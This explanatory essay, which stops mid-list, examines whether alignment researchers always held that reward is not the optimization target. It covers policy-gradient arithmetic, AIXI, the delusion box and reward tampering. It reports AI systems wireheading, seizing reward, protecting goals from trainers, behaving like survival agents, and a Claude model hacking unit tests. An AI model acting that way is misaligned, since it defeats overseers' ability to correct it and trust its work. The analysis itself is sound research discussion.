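# Did AI Risk Proponents Always Hold That Reward Is Not the Optimization Target?

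## What does reward do when a system is trained?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by giving its behaviour numerical scores, called *reward*, and adjusting the system according to them. RL has produced programs that play backgammon and Go, and AI companies now use it to turn language models into assistants that write software and solve mathematical problems. In everyday English, a reward is something a person gets and wants more of. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, have disagreed about whether a system trained by RL comes to want its reward.

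Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (July 2022) that systems trained with reward will not, in general, come to have reward as a goal. Several alignment researchers answered that the field already knew this. Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope replied that the field's founding authors had written the opposite. Judging between them requires knowing what reward does during training, which depends on the kind of algorithm.

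### Agent, policy, reward, return

An RL set-up has an *agent*, which acts, and an *environment*, which is everything the agent acts on. At each step the agent faces a situation (the *state*) and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward. For example, a cleaning robot might earn 1 for every piece of trash it drops into the bin and 0 for anything else. The *policy* is the robot's rule for acting. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function that gives every possible action a probability in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, usually with later ones discounted. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that.

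Turner opens his essay with a textbook definition of RL as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The definition doesn't specify what does the maximizing. In textbook usage, the agent includes both the policy and the procedure that keeps revising it. That procedure pushes towards higher reward, but it doesn't follow that the policy by itself pursues reward. In *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), Vladimir Mikulik uses "RL agent" to mean only the policy, because he thinks the policy makes the interesting decisions. Two people can therefore agree on all the equations and still disagree about whether "the agent maximizes reward".

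### One update by hand

Turner's essay is about *policy-gradient* methods, as he clarified in a note added in September 2023. The oldest well-known one is REINFORCE, from 1992, and a widely used descendant is proximal policy optimization (PPO). A few lines of arithmetic are enough to show how these methods work.

Take a policy for a single situation with two actions, A and B. The whole policy consists of two numbers, a and b, which machine-learning researchers call *logits*. A formula turns them into probabilities:

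p(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b), and p(B) = 1 − p(A)

Both numbers start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The policy draws at random and A comes up. The environment returns a reward r, and REINFORCE changes the two numbers:

new a = a + learning rate × r × (1 − p(A))

new b = b − learning rate × r × p(B)

The terms in p give the direction to move the numbers to make A more likely. The learning rate sets the general size of the steps, and r scales this one. The results below use a learning rate of 1.

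| Reward after action A | new a | new b | new p(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

Reward multiplies the change that training makes to a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Turner calls reward "a tool used to control the strength of parameter updates" in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024).

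He adds in a footnote that the real PPO equations use the *advantage*, roughly the amount by which an outcome beat expectations, where the simple account uses raw reward. With an expected reward of 0.5 in the example above, a reward of 1 moves p(A) to 0.62, and a reward of 0 now lowers it to 0.38. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular method for language models, compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct ones have an advantage of +0.75 and the others −0.25, before some rescaling. If all eight are correct, each still gets a reward of 1, but the advantages are zero and the policy does not change, as *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) notes.

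After such an update, the policy in the example still consists of two numbers, now 0.5 and −0.5, and neither is a record or a forecast of reward. The same rule would have produced the same two numbers if the policy had drawn B and received −1, so the finished policy doesn't show whether A was rewarded or B was penalized.

Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) makes the same point from the model's perspective. The model acts through a batch of episodes, and a separate function then scores them. The training code uses the scores to change the model's parameters so that high-scoring actions become more likely, but the model never receives a score. Ringer compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog was ever given a biscuit.

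This describes the usual arrangement, but a designer could also feed the reward value to the model, as a reader pointed out beneath Ringer's post. The missing input also doesn't settle what a more capable policy might pursue. Mikulik writes that a reward function cannot be the policy's objective, since "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". But people pursue posthumous fame, which they have no direct access to. The lack of direct access does support Mikulik's next remark, that a policy could at best pursue its own internal representation of reward, which may or may not be accurate. The arithmetic shows that a policy can do well under RL without representing reward. Whether some policies come to represent it and care about it anyway is an empirical question.

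### The button in the room

Now suppose somebody mounts a button in the cleaning robot's room, and pressing it produces a reward of 10. Putting trash away still earns 1.

A *planning system* (also called model-based) uses a model of the world to predict what each available action would lead to, then takes the action with the highest predicted score. Such a system can compare 1 with 10 and press the button without ever having pressed it before, but only if its model includes how the button works and it scores outcomes by the reward signal itself. A planner that scored outcomes by the amount of trash in the bin would leave the button alone. AIXI, a mathematical idealization of an intelligent agent that Turner himself calls explicitly a reward-maximizer, is a planner of the button-pressing kind.

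A policy-gradient learner makes no such comparison. Its probabilities change only in response to what it has done. If the chance of a press starts at one in a million per episode and training runs for ten thousand episodes, the odds are about 99 to 1 that the robot never presses the button and the reward of 10 never enters any calculation. Each success with the trash also makes a press less likely, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

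A single accidental press would change this. With two actions and the learning rate of 1 used above, one press rewarded with 10 would raise the probability of pressing from one in a million to over 99%. Real learning rates are far smaller, so the increase would be smaller too, but Turner concedes that a system that hits the button while exploring becomes more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the system can model what pressing it would do.

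An experiment on language models supports the point about untried actions. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only when their output contained a particular film quotation. A model that started with a probability of about 3.5% for the quotation learned to produce it after forty training steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it, and neither did models that the researchers had first trained to avoid the quotation. The task is artificial, which allowed the team to measure the starting probabilities precisely.

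However, they also found that RL could teach behaviour the original model practically never showed when the reward rose gradually with closeness to the target. Similarly, a reward that grew as the robot approached the button would lead it there step by step, even if nobody had intended that.

Some systems fall between the planner and the policy-gradient learner because they learn *estimates of future reward*. The classic technique is *temporal-difference learning*. After each step, it moves the estimate for the current situation part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate future reward for each action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally acting at random to explore. If the robot's estimate for binning the trash starts at 0 and moves halfway each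 time, it goes to 0.5, then 0.75, and approaches 1, the reward for the act. This number inside the system represents reward, unlike the logits of a policy-gradient learner, where a keeps rising without limit under steady reward. Some policy-gradient methods use estimates too. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict returns, but the critic only helps to compute the updates, and a separate policy chooses the actions.

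Until a value learner has pressed the button, its estimate for pressing is whatever the network happens to output. In a small room, random exploration will eventually lead the robot to press it. The estimate will then climb towards 10, and from then on the robot will press the button whenever it can. Mathematicians have proved that under suitable conditions, which include trying every action in every state again and again, learning converges on the policy with the highest possible return.

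Turner illustrates what the theorems would imply with an example of drugs on the far side of the world. If the drugs are rewarding enough, their high value spreads backwards from state to state until the learner sets off to get them. He argues that the theorems' conditions fail in reality, because a system that tried every action would soon destroy itself. This is a fair objection to using the theorems as forecasts, but it does less to answer the worry about one particular button, which may be as easy to reach as the bin.

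### Three senses of "optimize"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from three phrases that sound alike. A system is *optimized for* X when some process has shaped it according to how well it did on X. It is *optimizing for* X when it itself searches among options and picks those that do best on X. It is *optimal for* X when no other system would do better on X.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) strictly defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. By this standard a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though people shaped it to keep water in. Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, notes in his essay that evolution selected humans for replication, yet they do not care much about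 replication as such. If they did, he remarks, donating eggs and sperm would be far more popular.

After a reward of 1, the training rule has optimized the two-number policy for reward. The policy itself is not optimizing for anything, since it only draws an action at random according to fixed probabilities. If B gives no reward, the policy is not optimal either, because it still takes B 27% of the time. Long training with reward has made the cleaning robot superb with trash, but with a button in the room it is far from optimal for reward. Only the planner with an accurate model is optimizing for reward in the full sense. An argument that goes straight from "RL optimizes systems for reward" to "the system will press the button" therefore switches from one sense of optimizing to another, and it needs an account of how training would produce a system that presses the button.

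Two terms from the same 2019 paper recur throughout the literature. *Outer alignment* is the match between the training objective and what people want. *Inner alignment* is the match between that objective and what the trained system pursues.

Ringer describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that shows how the inner match can fail. They trained an agent on levels of a video game, CoinRun, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. On the training levels, "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment problem" only for systems that run a search of their own, and we can't tell from the CoinRun agent's behaviour whether it does.

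### How language models meet reward

Developers now train large language models in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word (a *token*), across an enormous body of text. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) reports a corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens, which also includes prompts and preference data for the RL stage. RL follows, usually after some further training on example answers. OpenAI states that its reasoning models learn through RL to write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

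Training a language model uses the same loop as the worked example, at a much larger scale. The actions are tokens. The training code samples several answers to a prompt, something scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. Clay and colleagues write the objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that RL started with. They say the penalty is meant to prevent garbled language and reward hacking, which means getting high scores in unintended ways.

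The source of the scores has changed. In early work, developers had people compare answers, trained a separate *reward model* on their preferences, and applied PPO. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), the field has since shifted towards computing rewards with a fixed function, such as one that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct, often in combination with GRPO, which needs no critic. For open-ended tasks, developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model uses to mark the answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats rubrics as a third kind of reward alongside human feedback and verifiable answers.

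A reward of this sort usually gives the whole answer one number. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the update strengthens the detour along with the rest, at least until enough other samples have succeeded without it. RL on a language model also starts from a policy that can already do a great deal. Clay and colleagues found that when only complete success is rewarded, the outcome depends heavily on how likely the model was to produce the behaviour beforehand. Unlike the robot in the example, which began with no notion of reward, a language model may have read a good deal about reward before RL begins. Turner noted in 2022 that pretraining changes the computations RL starts with, in a way he had "not yet tried to analyze".

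## What does the claim say, and what would make "we always said this" true?

Turner published his essay on 25 July 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. He made several claims of different strength in it and later changed some of the wording. Whether the field already knew what he wrote depends on the claim and the version.

### What Turner argued in 2022

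*Reward is not the optimization target* defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In Turner's example, a reward optimizer would rather receive the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without receiving the reward. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally or searching for ways to get it. A high score in training is not enough to show that an agent meets it, because the reward and the task usually come together in training. Testing for it requires separating the two and seeing which one the agent picks.

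Turner argues that deep RL, meaning RL on neural networks, will not in general produce agents motivated mainly by reward. He expects generally intelligent RL agents to care somewhat about reward, as some people do, but to have other, stronger motives.

Turner starts with a story about a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The taste of the first bite triggers a reward in the brain. The brain then works out which thoughts led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations, a process researchers call *credit assignment*. The thoughts might be that it will be fun to see friends, that the pizza shop is nearby, or that it is time to take out a wallet. None of them is about reward, so credit assignment does not strengthen any desire for reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that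 thought, and with enough repetition the person would come to act for the sake of reward. Turner therefore grants that an agent can come to optimize reward, but he thinks the most direct route starts from an agent that already makes decisions for the sake of reward.

People are an awkward example for him, though. In a footnote he guesses that most people would prefer the pleasure without the pizza to the pizza without the pleasure, which is close to the choice that defines a reward optimizer. He answers that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are probably different things, though he admits he does not know how they are related. He also calls people the strongest remaining evidence that a learner can come to value reward for itself, since some people value it strongly and many value it a little.

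The second story is about a robot that a human trains by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in the can. Turner's robot understands exactly what the button does, unlike the robot in the earlier button example, which had never tried its button and knew nothing about it. Here he replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to get rid of its pleasant associations. The robot considers pressing the button itself, and predicts that doing so would make it press the button more often in future. Turner asks why it would want that, since training has strengthened its thoughts about trash and a plan for acquiring cognition updates does nothing about trash.

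The argument depends on which thoughts training has strengthened. Turner considers the objection that an agent early in training might think "putting trash away will lead to reward" and act on it, which would strengthen the thought. He replies that an agent in a blue room might equally think that putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, and asks why anyone would consider either scenario. This reply is fair for a robot that starts with random parameters but poor for a language model that has read about reward before RL begins, and in 2025 Turner withdrew it for such models.

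Other readers would argue that training selects for whatever earns high reward, so it is bound to produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that try to maximize it, an example Mikulik had also used. Selecting for X does not always produce something that optimizes X, so selection alone cannot show that AI training will produce agents that want reward.

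He adds a more concrete reason. Suppose an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in every training level. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. So as long as the scoring makes no mistakes, training favours neither the reward-seeker nor the goal-seeker. But suppose the human pressing the robot's button is fooled in 5 episodes out of 100, because trash under the rug looks like a clean floor. A robot that pursues the button press can collect the reward in those five episodes with less work than a robot that pursues clean floors. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised an objection of this kind in the comments.

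Turner's last argument is about agents that already have other goals. A robot that wants a clean room and understands how training works will foresee that pressing the button would train it to want to press the button. The room would then stay dirty, so the robot leaves the button alone. Turner thinks the same reasoning holds for most goals and explains why people usually don't wirehead. They care about things such as dogs, and wireheading would make them stop caring.

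This argument assumes that the robot acquired its interest in trash before it met the button, correctly predicts how training would change it, and acts on that prediction. The argument is also worrying, because a robot that protects its goals from the button has the same reason to protect them from the people who train it. Quintin Pope says in a footnote that the AI would probably want control over the button to protect its goals, and he calls this power-seeking as distinct from reward-seeking.

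Turner told readers to treat any reasoning that starts from reward optimization as suspect until it has other support, and to stop worrying about finding objectives that would be safe to maximize. In both remarks he was criticizing other people's work, which helps explain why the argument that followed was partly about who had believed what.

### Three claims under one title

Turner numbered two claims in 2022. In December 2025 he listed three, adding a definitional claim that he said he should have marked from the start because he had been making it throughout.

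| Claim | Content | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Training on reward does not by itself make the trained system want reward | A proof that any system trained on reward must want it |
| Goal-specification | A reward function is a tool for shaping behaviour and should not be read as a statement of a goal | Realistic cases where treating the reward function as a goal gives a better account of what training does |
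| Prediction | Realistic RL-trained systems will not primarily pursue their reward signal | Trained systems that reliably give up the task to get the reward |

One counterexample to the opposite view is enough to establish the definitional claim, and the two-number policy from the worked example is one, because it doesn't want anything. The claim is still worth making because people get it wrong. In his forum review of *Reward is not the optimization target*, Olli Järviniemi wrote that one might doubt whether anybody makes the mistakes Turner describes, but that he had made them himself.

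The goal-specification claim is about how designers should think. A *utility function* expresses how good outcomes are relative to one another. If the reward function in the room with the button were a utility function, one press would be worth ten pieces of trash. The people who built the room do not believe this, and a robot that has never pressed the button does not behave as if it were true. Designers also often add small rewards for intermediate steps, such as moving towards the trash, although nobody values the movement for itself. Turner mentions this practice, *reward shaping*, as the most prominent exception to the habit of reading rewards as preferences. Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. The 2019 paper on learned optimization calls the reward function a "base objective", and one of its authors later replied to Turner that this was only a choice of words.

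The prediction is a forecast about real systems, and only evidence about real systems can settle it.

A person can accept the definitional claim and reject the prediction. The definition of a job doesn't require employees to work for the money, but many do. Similarly, someone can agree that RL doesn't guarantee a system that seeks reward and still think it 95% likely that most capable systems will seek it. They might think that reward-seeking earns a higher score whenever the scoring is imperfect, or that language models already have a concept of reward and training will strengthen it.

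Järviniemi holds this combination of views. In a review, he ranked Turner's essay among the top posts of its year for correcting people who thought reward was the target by definition or by design. He later retracted the review, then reinstated it with a clarification. He considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely and wished he had made it clearer that this is compatible with the essay's main point. As a real-life example, he gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model that hacked unit tests, the small automatic checks programmers run on their code.

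Turner would not accept the example, because he classes hard-coded test answers as specification gaming and says the essay was about systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake. The essay's 2022 wording leaves room for both readings. A model that hard-codes the answers has obtained the reward without doing the task, which sounds like the choice that defines a reward optimizer. But the model may be trying to pass the test, not to get the reward that follows. To find out, someone would have to separate the two by offering the model only a passed test or only the reward.

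Järviniemi also complained that "maximizing reward" is not well defined. Reward could mean a number in the computer's memory, the button press that normally causes the number, or the approval of the person who presses the button, and it could be totaled over one episode or the whole future. A robot that pursued approval would not tamper with the memory, and a robot that cared only about a single episode would have little use for a plan that takes a year. So anyone who predicts whether trained systems will maximize reward has to say which quantity they mean.

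### What Turner changed afterwards

The first version described reward in policy-gradient training as reinforcing the computations that came before it. Turner had concluded from this that agents that do not think about reward before they receive it will not become reward optimizers, because there would be no reward-directed thoughts to reinforce. On 15 November 2022 he announced that the description was not true in general. In the revised text, reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, and it can also build new computations. For example, an agent could already predict that pizza will be rewarding and know how to raise a slice to its mouth, and training could connect the two into a new motive. Turner calls this "only one possible direction" in which values might form. He had ruled out such agents becoming reward optimizers, and after the revision he considered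 it unlikely.

The note of 18 September 2023 limits *Reward is not the optimization target* to "the model-free policy gradient setting", which leaves out planning systems. However, Turner kept a passage in which he says that the key lessons apply to the general case. There he allows that the algorithm might matter for the prediction, but he does not think it matters for the goal-specification claim, as long as the algorithm uses reward to compute small adjustments to the system.

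Turner also softened the end of his goal-specification claim. In the forum version, he concludes that reward is "not an optimization target at all". In a later wording, he concludes that reward does not automatically describe the trained AI's values, which is much easier to accept and is close to the definitional claim.

The narrowed claim does not cover planning systems, so an author who wrote years ago that such a system would seize its own reward has not contradicted it. A critic who objected in August 2022 that Turner was overstating his case was responding to a stronger text than the one readers find today.

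### A test for "we always said this"

The sentence "we always said this" becomes checkable once somebody has answered four questions about it:

1. Who are "we"?
2. Which of the three claims is "this"?
3. From what date?
4. Does a given text state the claim, imply it, leave it alone or contradict it?

Turner conceded in a 2022 footnote that several alignment researchers he had met had already absorbed the point, perhaps not in so many words, and he cited Mikulik's 2019 essay for part of it. So nobody disputes that some people knew. It is a much larger claim that the field knew, and a sentence by one author is weak evidence of what another believed.

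The date of a source matters because of the word "always". A 2019 paper can show that its authors held the view three years before Turner published, but not that someone who had been writing about reward since 2001 held it all along. Turner's essay may have influenced a comment written in August 2022.

For the fourth question the grades need definitions:

- *Stated*: the author asserts the claim in some form of words. The author need not use Turner's vocabulary.
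- *Implied*: the claim follows from what the author wrote, together with things the author evidently accepted at the time.
- *Silent*: the text is compatible with the claim and with its denial.
- *Contradicted*: the author asserts something that cannot be true if the claim is true.

"Implied" is the grade people will argue about, because a reader who already knows the answer sees hints of it everywhere. If the inference needs a premise the author never expressed, the text counts as silent. Silence is not evidence for either side, since an author writing about another danger did not have to discuss what trained systems want.

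The same author can earn different grades in different places, as Turner insisted in the discussion below his essay. By his standard, a researcher who agrees with the point when pressed but keeps making statements that conflict with it has not understood it. This is strict, since people often write loosely about things they know well. But stating the claim in one text doesn't remove a contradiction in another, and an honest account has to report both.

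Here is an invented sentence to try the test on. Suppose an alignment researcher had written in 2015:

"The reward function states the goal we want the system to have, but nothing guarantees that training will produce a system with that goal."

| Claim tested | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Stated | The second half denies that training on reward guarantees a system that pursues it |
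| Goal-specification | Contradicted | The first half treats the reward function as a statement of a goal |
| Prediction | Silent | "Nothing guarantees" fits a chance of 1% or of 99% |

The researcher could quote this sentence in 2022 as proof of having said it all along, and Turner could quote it as proof of the mistake he was attacking. Both would be right, because they would be making different claims.

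Small changes in wording change the grades. If the researcher had added "though I expect that most capable systems will pursue the reward anyway", the grade for the prediction would change from silent to contradicted, and the definitional claim would still be stated. If the sentence had read "training sometimes gives us a system that pursues something other than reward", it would only imply the definitional claim, by showing that training doesn't guarantee a system that pursues reward. A warning that the system will "look for ways to increase its reward" would be harder to grade. It contradicts the prediction if the author means that reward is the system's main motive, but not if the author means a weaker interest in reward, which Turner himself expects.

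### Idealized agents and loose phrases

Two kinds of passage are easy to misgrade.

Theorists often study an idealized agent that maximizes reward by construction, such as AIXI, to find out what follows. A proof that such an agent would take control of its reward contradicts Turner's prediction only if the author applies the result to systems that people train, for instance by writing that advanced RL systems will come to resemble the ideal agent. Turner makes the same distinction. He accepts that AIXI would wirehead but denies that AIXI is the limit of any real-world intelligence trained by RL. When a proof about an ideal agent appears in a book about the dangers of real machines, the nearby pages usually show whether the author applied it to trained systems. Evidence of this would include a scenario involving a trained machine, a probability that the outcome will occur, or a safety measure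 that is useful only against a machine whose goal is its reward.

The other is shorthand. "The agent maximizes reward" is true of the training procedure, but it needs an argument when it is about the trained policy. One text Turner criticizes is an RL survey in which the agent has to search for the policy with the most reinforcement over the long run. An agent that does this search includes the learning procedure, so the survey can be correct. Turner also quotes Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, who had noted that even experts "sometimes sloppily talk" as if RL agents made plans to maximize future reward. Turner thinks that in many cases the experts really believe it. He says he believed it himself, even though he wrote his doctoral thesis on RL theory.

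Since the phrase alone fits either reading, it helps to replace it with the harmless version and see whether the author's argument still works. The argument "the agent maximizes reward, so after more training it will put away more trash" still works when its first half becomes "training favours behaviour that earns reward". The argument "the agent maximizes reward, so it will seize the button as soon as it understands what the button does" fails after the same replacement, because nothing connects past training on trash with a new interest in the button. An author who argues in the second way without explaining how that interest arises has made a real mistake.

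Other evidence can support the result. Some authors consistently use separate words for the training procedure and the trained policy. Some discuss a case in which the task and the reward favor different behavior, and say which one they expect the system to follow. Authors' replies to challenges are also informative, although replies given after July 2022 are weaker evidence of what they thought before then.

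Turner's dispute with Yoshua Bengio shows how hard it can be to tell which claim someone is making. In a comment under *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner reported that Bengio had told an alignment workshop that RL agents will maximize reward, and had been incredulous when Turner disagreed. A reader suggested that Bengio might have meant that training looks for a policy with high reward, which Turner does not deny. Turner answered that Bengio had been talking about trained policies in situations outside their training, and that the next slide cited a paper by Cohen that advocates a very strong version of that view. He also reported that Bengio later seemed to back down, in a way that Turner could not reconcile with the slides. All of this is Turner's account. If it is accurate, the citation is better evidence of what Bengio meant than the disputed phrase, because it shows which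 conclusion the phrase was there to support.

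## Where did the picture of a reward-maximizing learner come from?

Michael Cohen, whose paper Turner reported seeing on Bengio's slides, works in a mathematical tradition that studies ideal agents. That tradition begins with AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed as a formal definition of intelligence. Later authors modeled RL agents as AIXI, or something close to it, and worked out what such an agent would do if it could interfere with its own reward. Some then applied the results to machines people might build.

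### An agent that wants reward by definition

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter starts from the idea that most if not all facets of intelligence amount to maximizing some utility function. For AIXI, that utility is total reward.

AIXI does not know what world it is in. It considers every world that a computer program could simulate, rewards included, and rules out the programs that don't fit what it has seen so far. Among the rest, shorter programs count for more, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. AIXI then compares its possible actions. In simplified form, the value of an action is:

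sum over all remaining worlds of (weight of the world × total future reward in that world after the action)

AIXI takes the action with the highest value. Suppose it controls the cleaning robot and has never touched the button, and only two programs fit its experience. In the first, 10 bits long, the button does nothing. In the second, 12 bits long, a press gives a reward of 10. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If only the next reward matters, a press is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 and putting trash away is worth 1, so AIXI presses the button. The policy-gradient robot would have had to press the button by accident before it could learn to press it.

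Nobody can run AIXI, which Hutter calls "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm" in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he and Shane Legg explain that no computer can calculate the weights exactly, and that working out the expected rewards would be infeasible even if one could. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) concludes that any agent people build for complicated real-world goals will have to rely on a learned estimate of how good a situation is. Such an agent would pursue its estimate even where the estimate is wrong.

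Legg and Hutter also use reward to measure intelligence. An agent's score is its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents it as the upper bound. This can lead people to assume that trained systems will become more like AIXI as they become more intelligent, and will therefore come to pursue reward.

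The measure does not support that conclusion because it covers every environment, including rooms where an agent loses points if it ignores a button. Developers train systems in far fewer environments, and in those, as Turner argued, an agent that wants to complete the task may score as well as one that wants reward.

Hutter's texts describe an ideal agent and make no forecast about trained systems, so they are silent on all three claims.

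### The delusion box

According to the reference article *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau formalized the problem in their 2011 paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They placed an imaginary device, the delusion box, between an AIXI-like agent and the world. The agent can program the box to change anything it observes, including its reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. It can therefore set the box to show a reward of 1 forever.

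The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r the average reward it expects to earn without using it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P × 1, because the reward is certain if the box is there. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes a perfect reward in the world that has no box. With r = 0.6, the numbers are:

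| Probability of a box | Using it is worth at least | Not using it is worth at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Undecided |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.72 | Undecided |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.68 | The agent uses the box |

In general, Ring and Orseau find that the agent will use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.71 here. The threshold is higher for an agent that earns more from honest work, at about 0.91 when r = 0.9.

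A planner with a long future would try the box at a much lower P. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and a failed attempt uses up one step without reward. Trying the box yields a total reward of 1,000 if the box exists and 599.4 if it doesn't, while never trying yields 600. Trying has the higher expected reward once P exceeds about 0.15%.

Three of the four agents that Ring and Orseau studied use the box. One has a goal instead of a reward, but its goal is defined by what it observes, which the box can fake. Another is designed to predict its observations correctly, so it uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids the box, because it learns nothing from inputs it has made up. The problem therefore affects any agent whose objective depends only on its own inputs, not just agents that maximize reward.

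Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only remaining threat to an RL agent that has set the box to 1 is that something will replace its code with a program that no longer sets the box, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only purpose is to survive.

They present these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems, and they relate them to real machines. They say an intelligent agent will likely find a shortcut of this kind, and they conclude that "optimal real-world" RL agents with a delusion box can behave like survival agents. However, an optimal RL agent, by their definition, already maximizes reward. They don't say that training would produce one, so they don't address any of the three claims. Their one example of an ordinary robot is one that learns to drive in circles after being rewarded for moving forward without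 hitting anything. This is specification gaming, which Turner does not dispute.

### Agents that leave the button alone

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) is harder to reconcile with Turner. Dewey argued that reinforcement learning (RL), when used in the real world, can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. Since this is not a human goal, he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on RL to often work at cross-purposes with people. As worded, the argument contradicts the definitional claim and the prediction. It also contradicts the goal-specification claim, because it treats reward as the agent's goal.

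A defender could reply that Dewey's paper covers only planners like AIXI, but he wrote about using RL in the real world, where people had been training ordinary learners for decades. His conclusion also fails the replacement test from the previous section, because "training favours behaviour that earns reward" gives no reason to expect a conflict with people.

Dewey proposed a *value learner* as the remedy. It starts out unsure which utility function is right, and its designers specify what counts as evidence. If they specify that a button press counts only when a person makes it, the cleaning robot learns nothing about what people want by pressing the button itself, so it has no reason to. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, argues that an advanced RL agent keeps working against each safeguard people add to stop it wireheading,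 while an agent of Dewey's type doesn't have this problem. However, Dewey's type of agent might drug people to make them easier to satisfy.

Bill Hibbard similarly suggested defining an agent's utility on its model of the world, not on its raw inputs. This only works if the model is accurate, but Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways first, just as a person who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer would.

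Tom Everitt and Hutter accepted Hibbard's argument. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), they compare two chess players. One has a utility function for winning and tries to reach a winning position. The other is an RL agent in the AIXI sense and tries to make its sensors report the maximum reward. Everitt and Hutter propose a third kind of agent that treats the reward signal as evidence about the true utility function. All three are ideal agents, so this paper doesn't address Turner's claims either.

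The later work on *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, came out before Turner's essay and is closer to his position. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, finds that whether an RL agent would have a reason to tamper depends on its design. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, recommends *current-RF optimization*, in which an agent judges every possible future by the reward function (RF) it has now.

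Suppose the robot could edit its reward function so that each piece of trash earned 10 instead of 1. A planner that maximized its future reward signal would make the edit. A current-RF planner would gain nothing from it, because the edit would put no more trash in the bin. Turner's robot leaves its button alone for much the same reason, because it judges the future by what it cares about now. Everitt and his colleagues describe a design that engineers have to choose, whereas Turner expects ordinary training to produce something like it.

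Their work therefore implies a version of the definitional claim, because it describes RL agents that do not want to control their reward signal. It contradicts the goal-specification claim, because the current-RF agent's goal is whatever its reward function expresses. It does not address the prediction. They also write that RL agents "are designed to maximize reward", but the examples that follow are chess and Go programs that win games, and the phrase is not misleading there.

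### The 2022 argument and its six assumptions

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealized agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes. In their example, a magic box displays a number showing how good the state of the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as the number on the box or as whatever number the camera saw, and both explanations fit every observation so far. It can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

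The argument that such an agent would end in catastrophe rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person would. Cohen later explained that this includes hypotheses about where reward comes from, and regretted not making it clearer.
2. It understands what it could gain by learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in tendency to dismiss the camera explanation in favour of the box.
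4. A test that separates the two explanations is cheap.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why an achievement is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. The achievement in question is taking control of its own reward.
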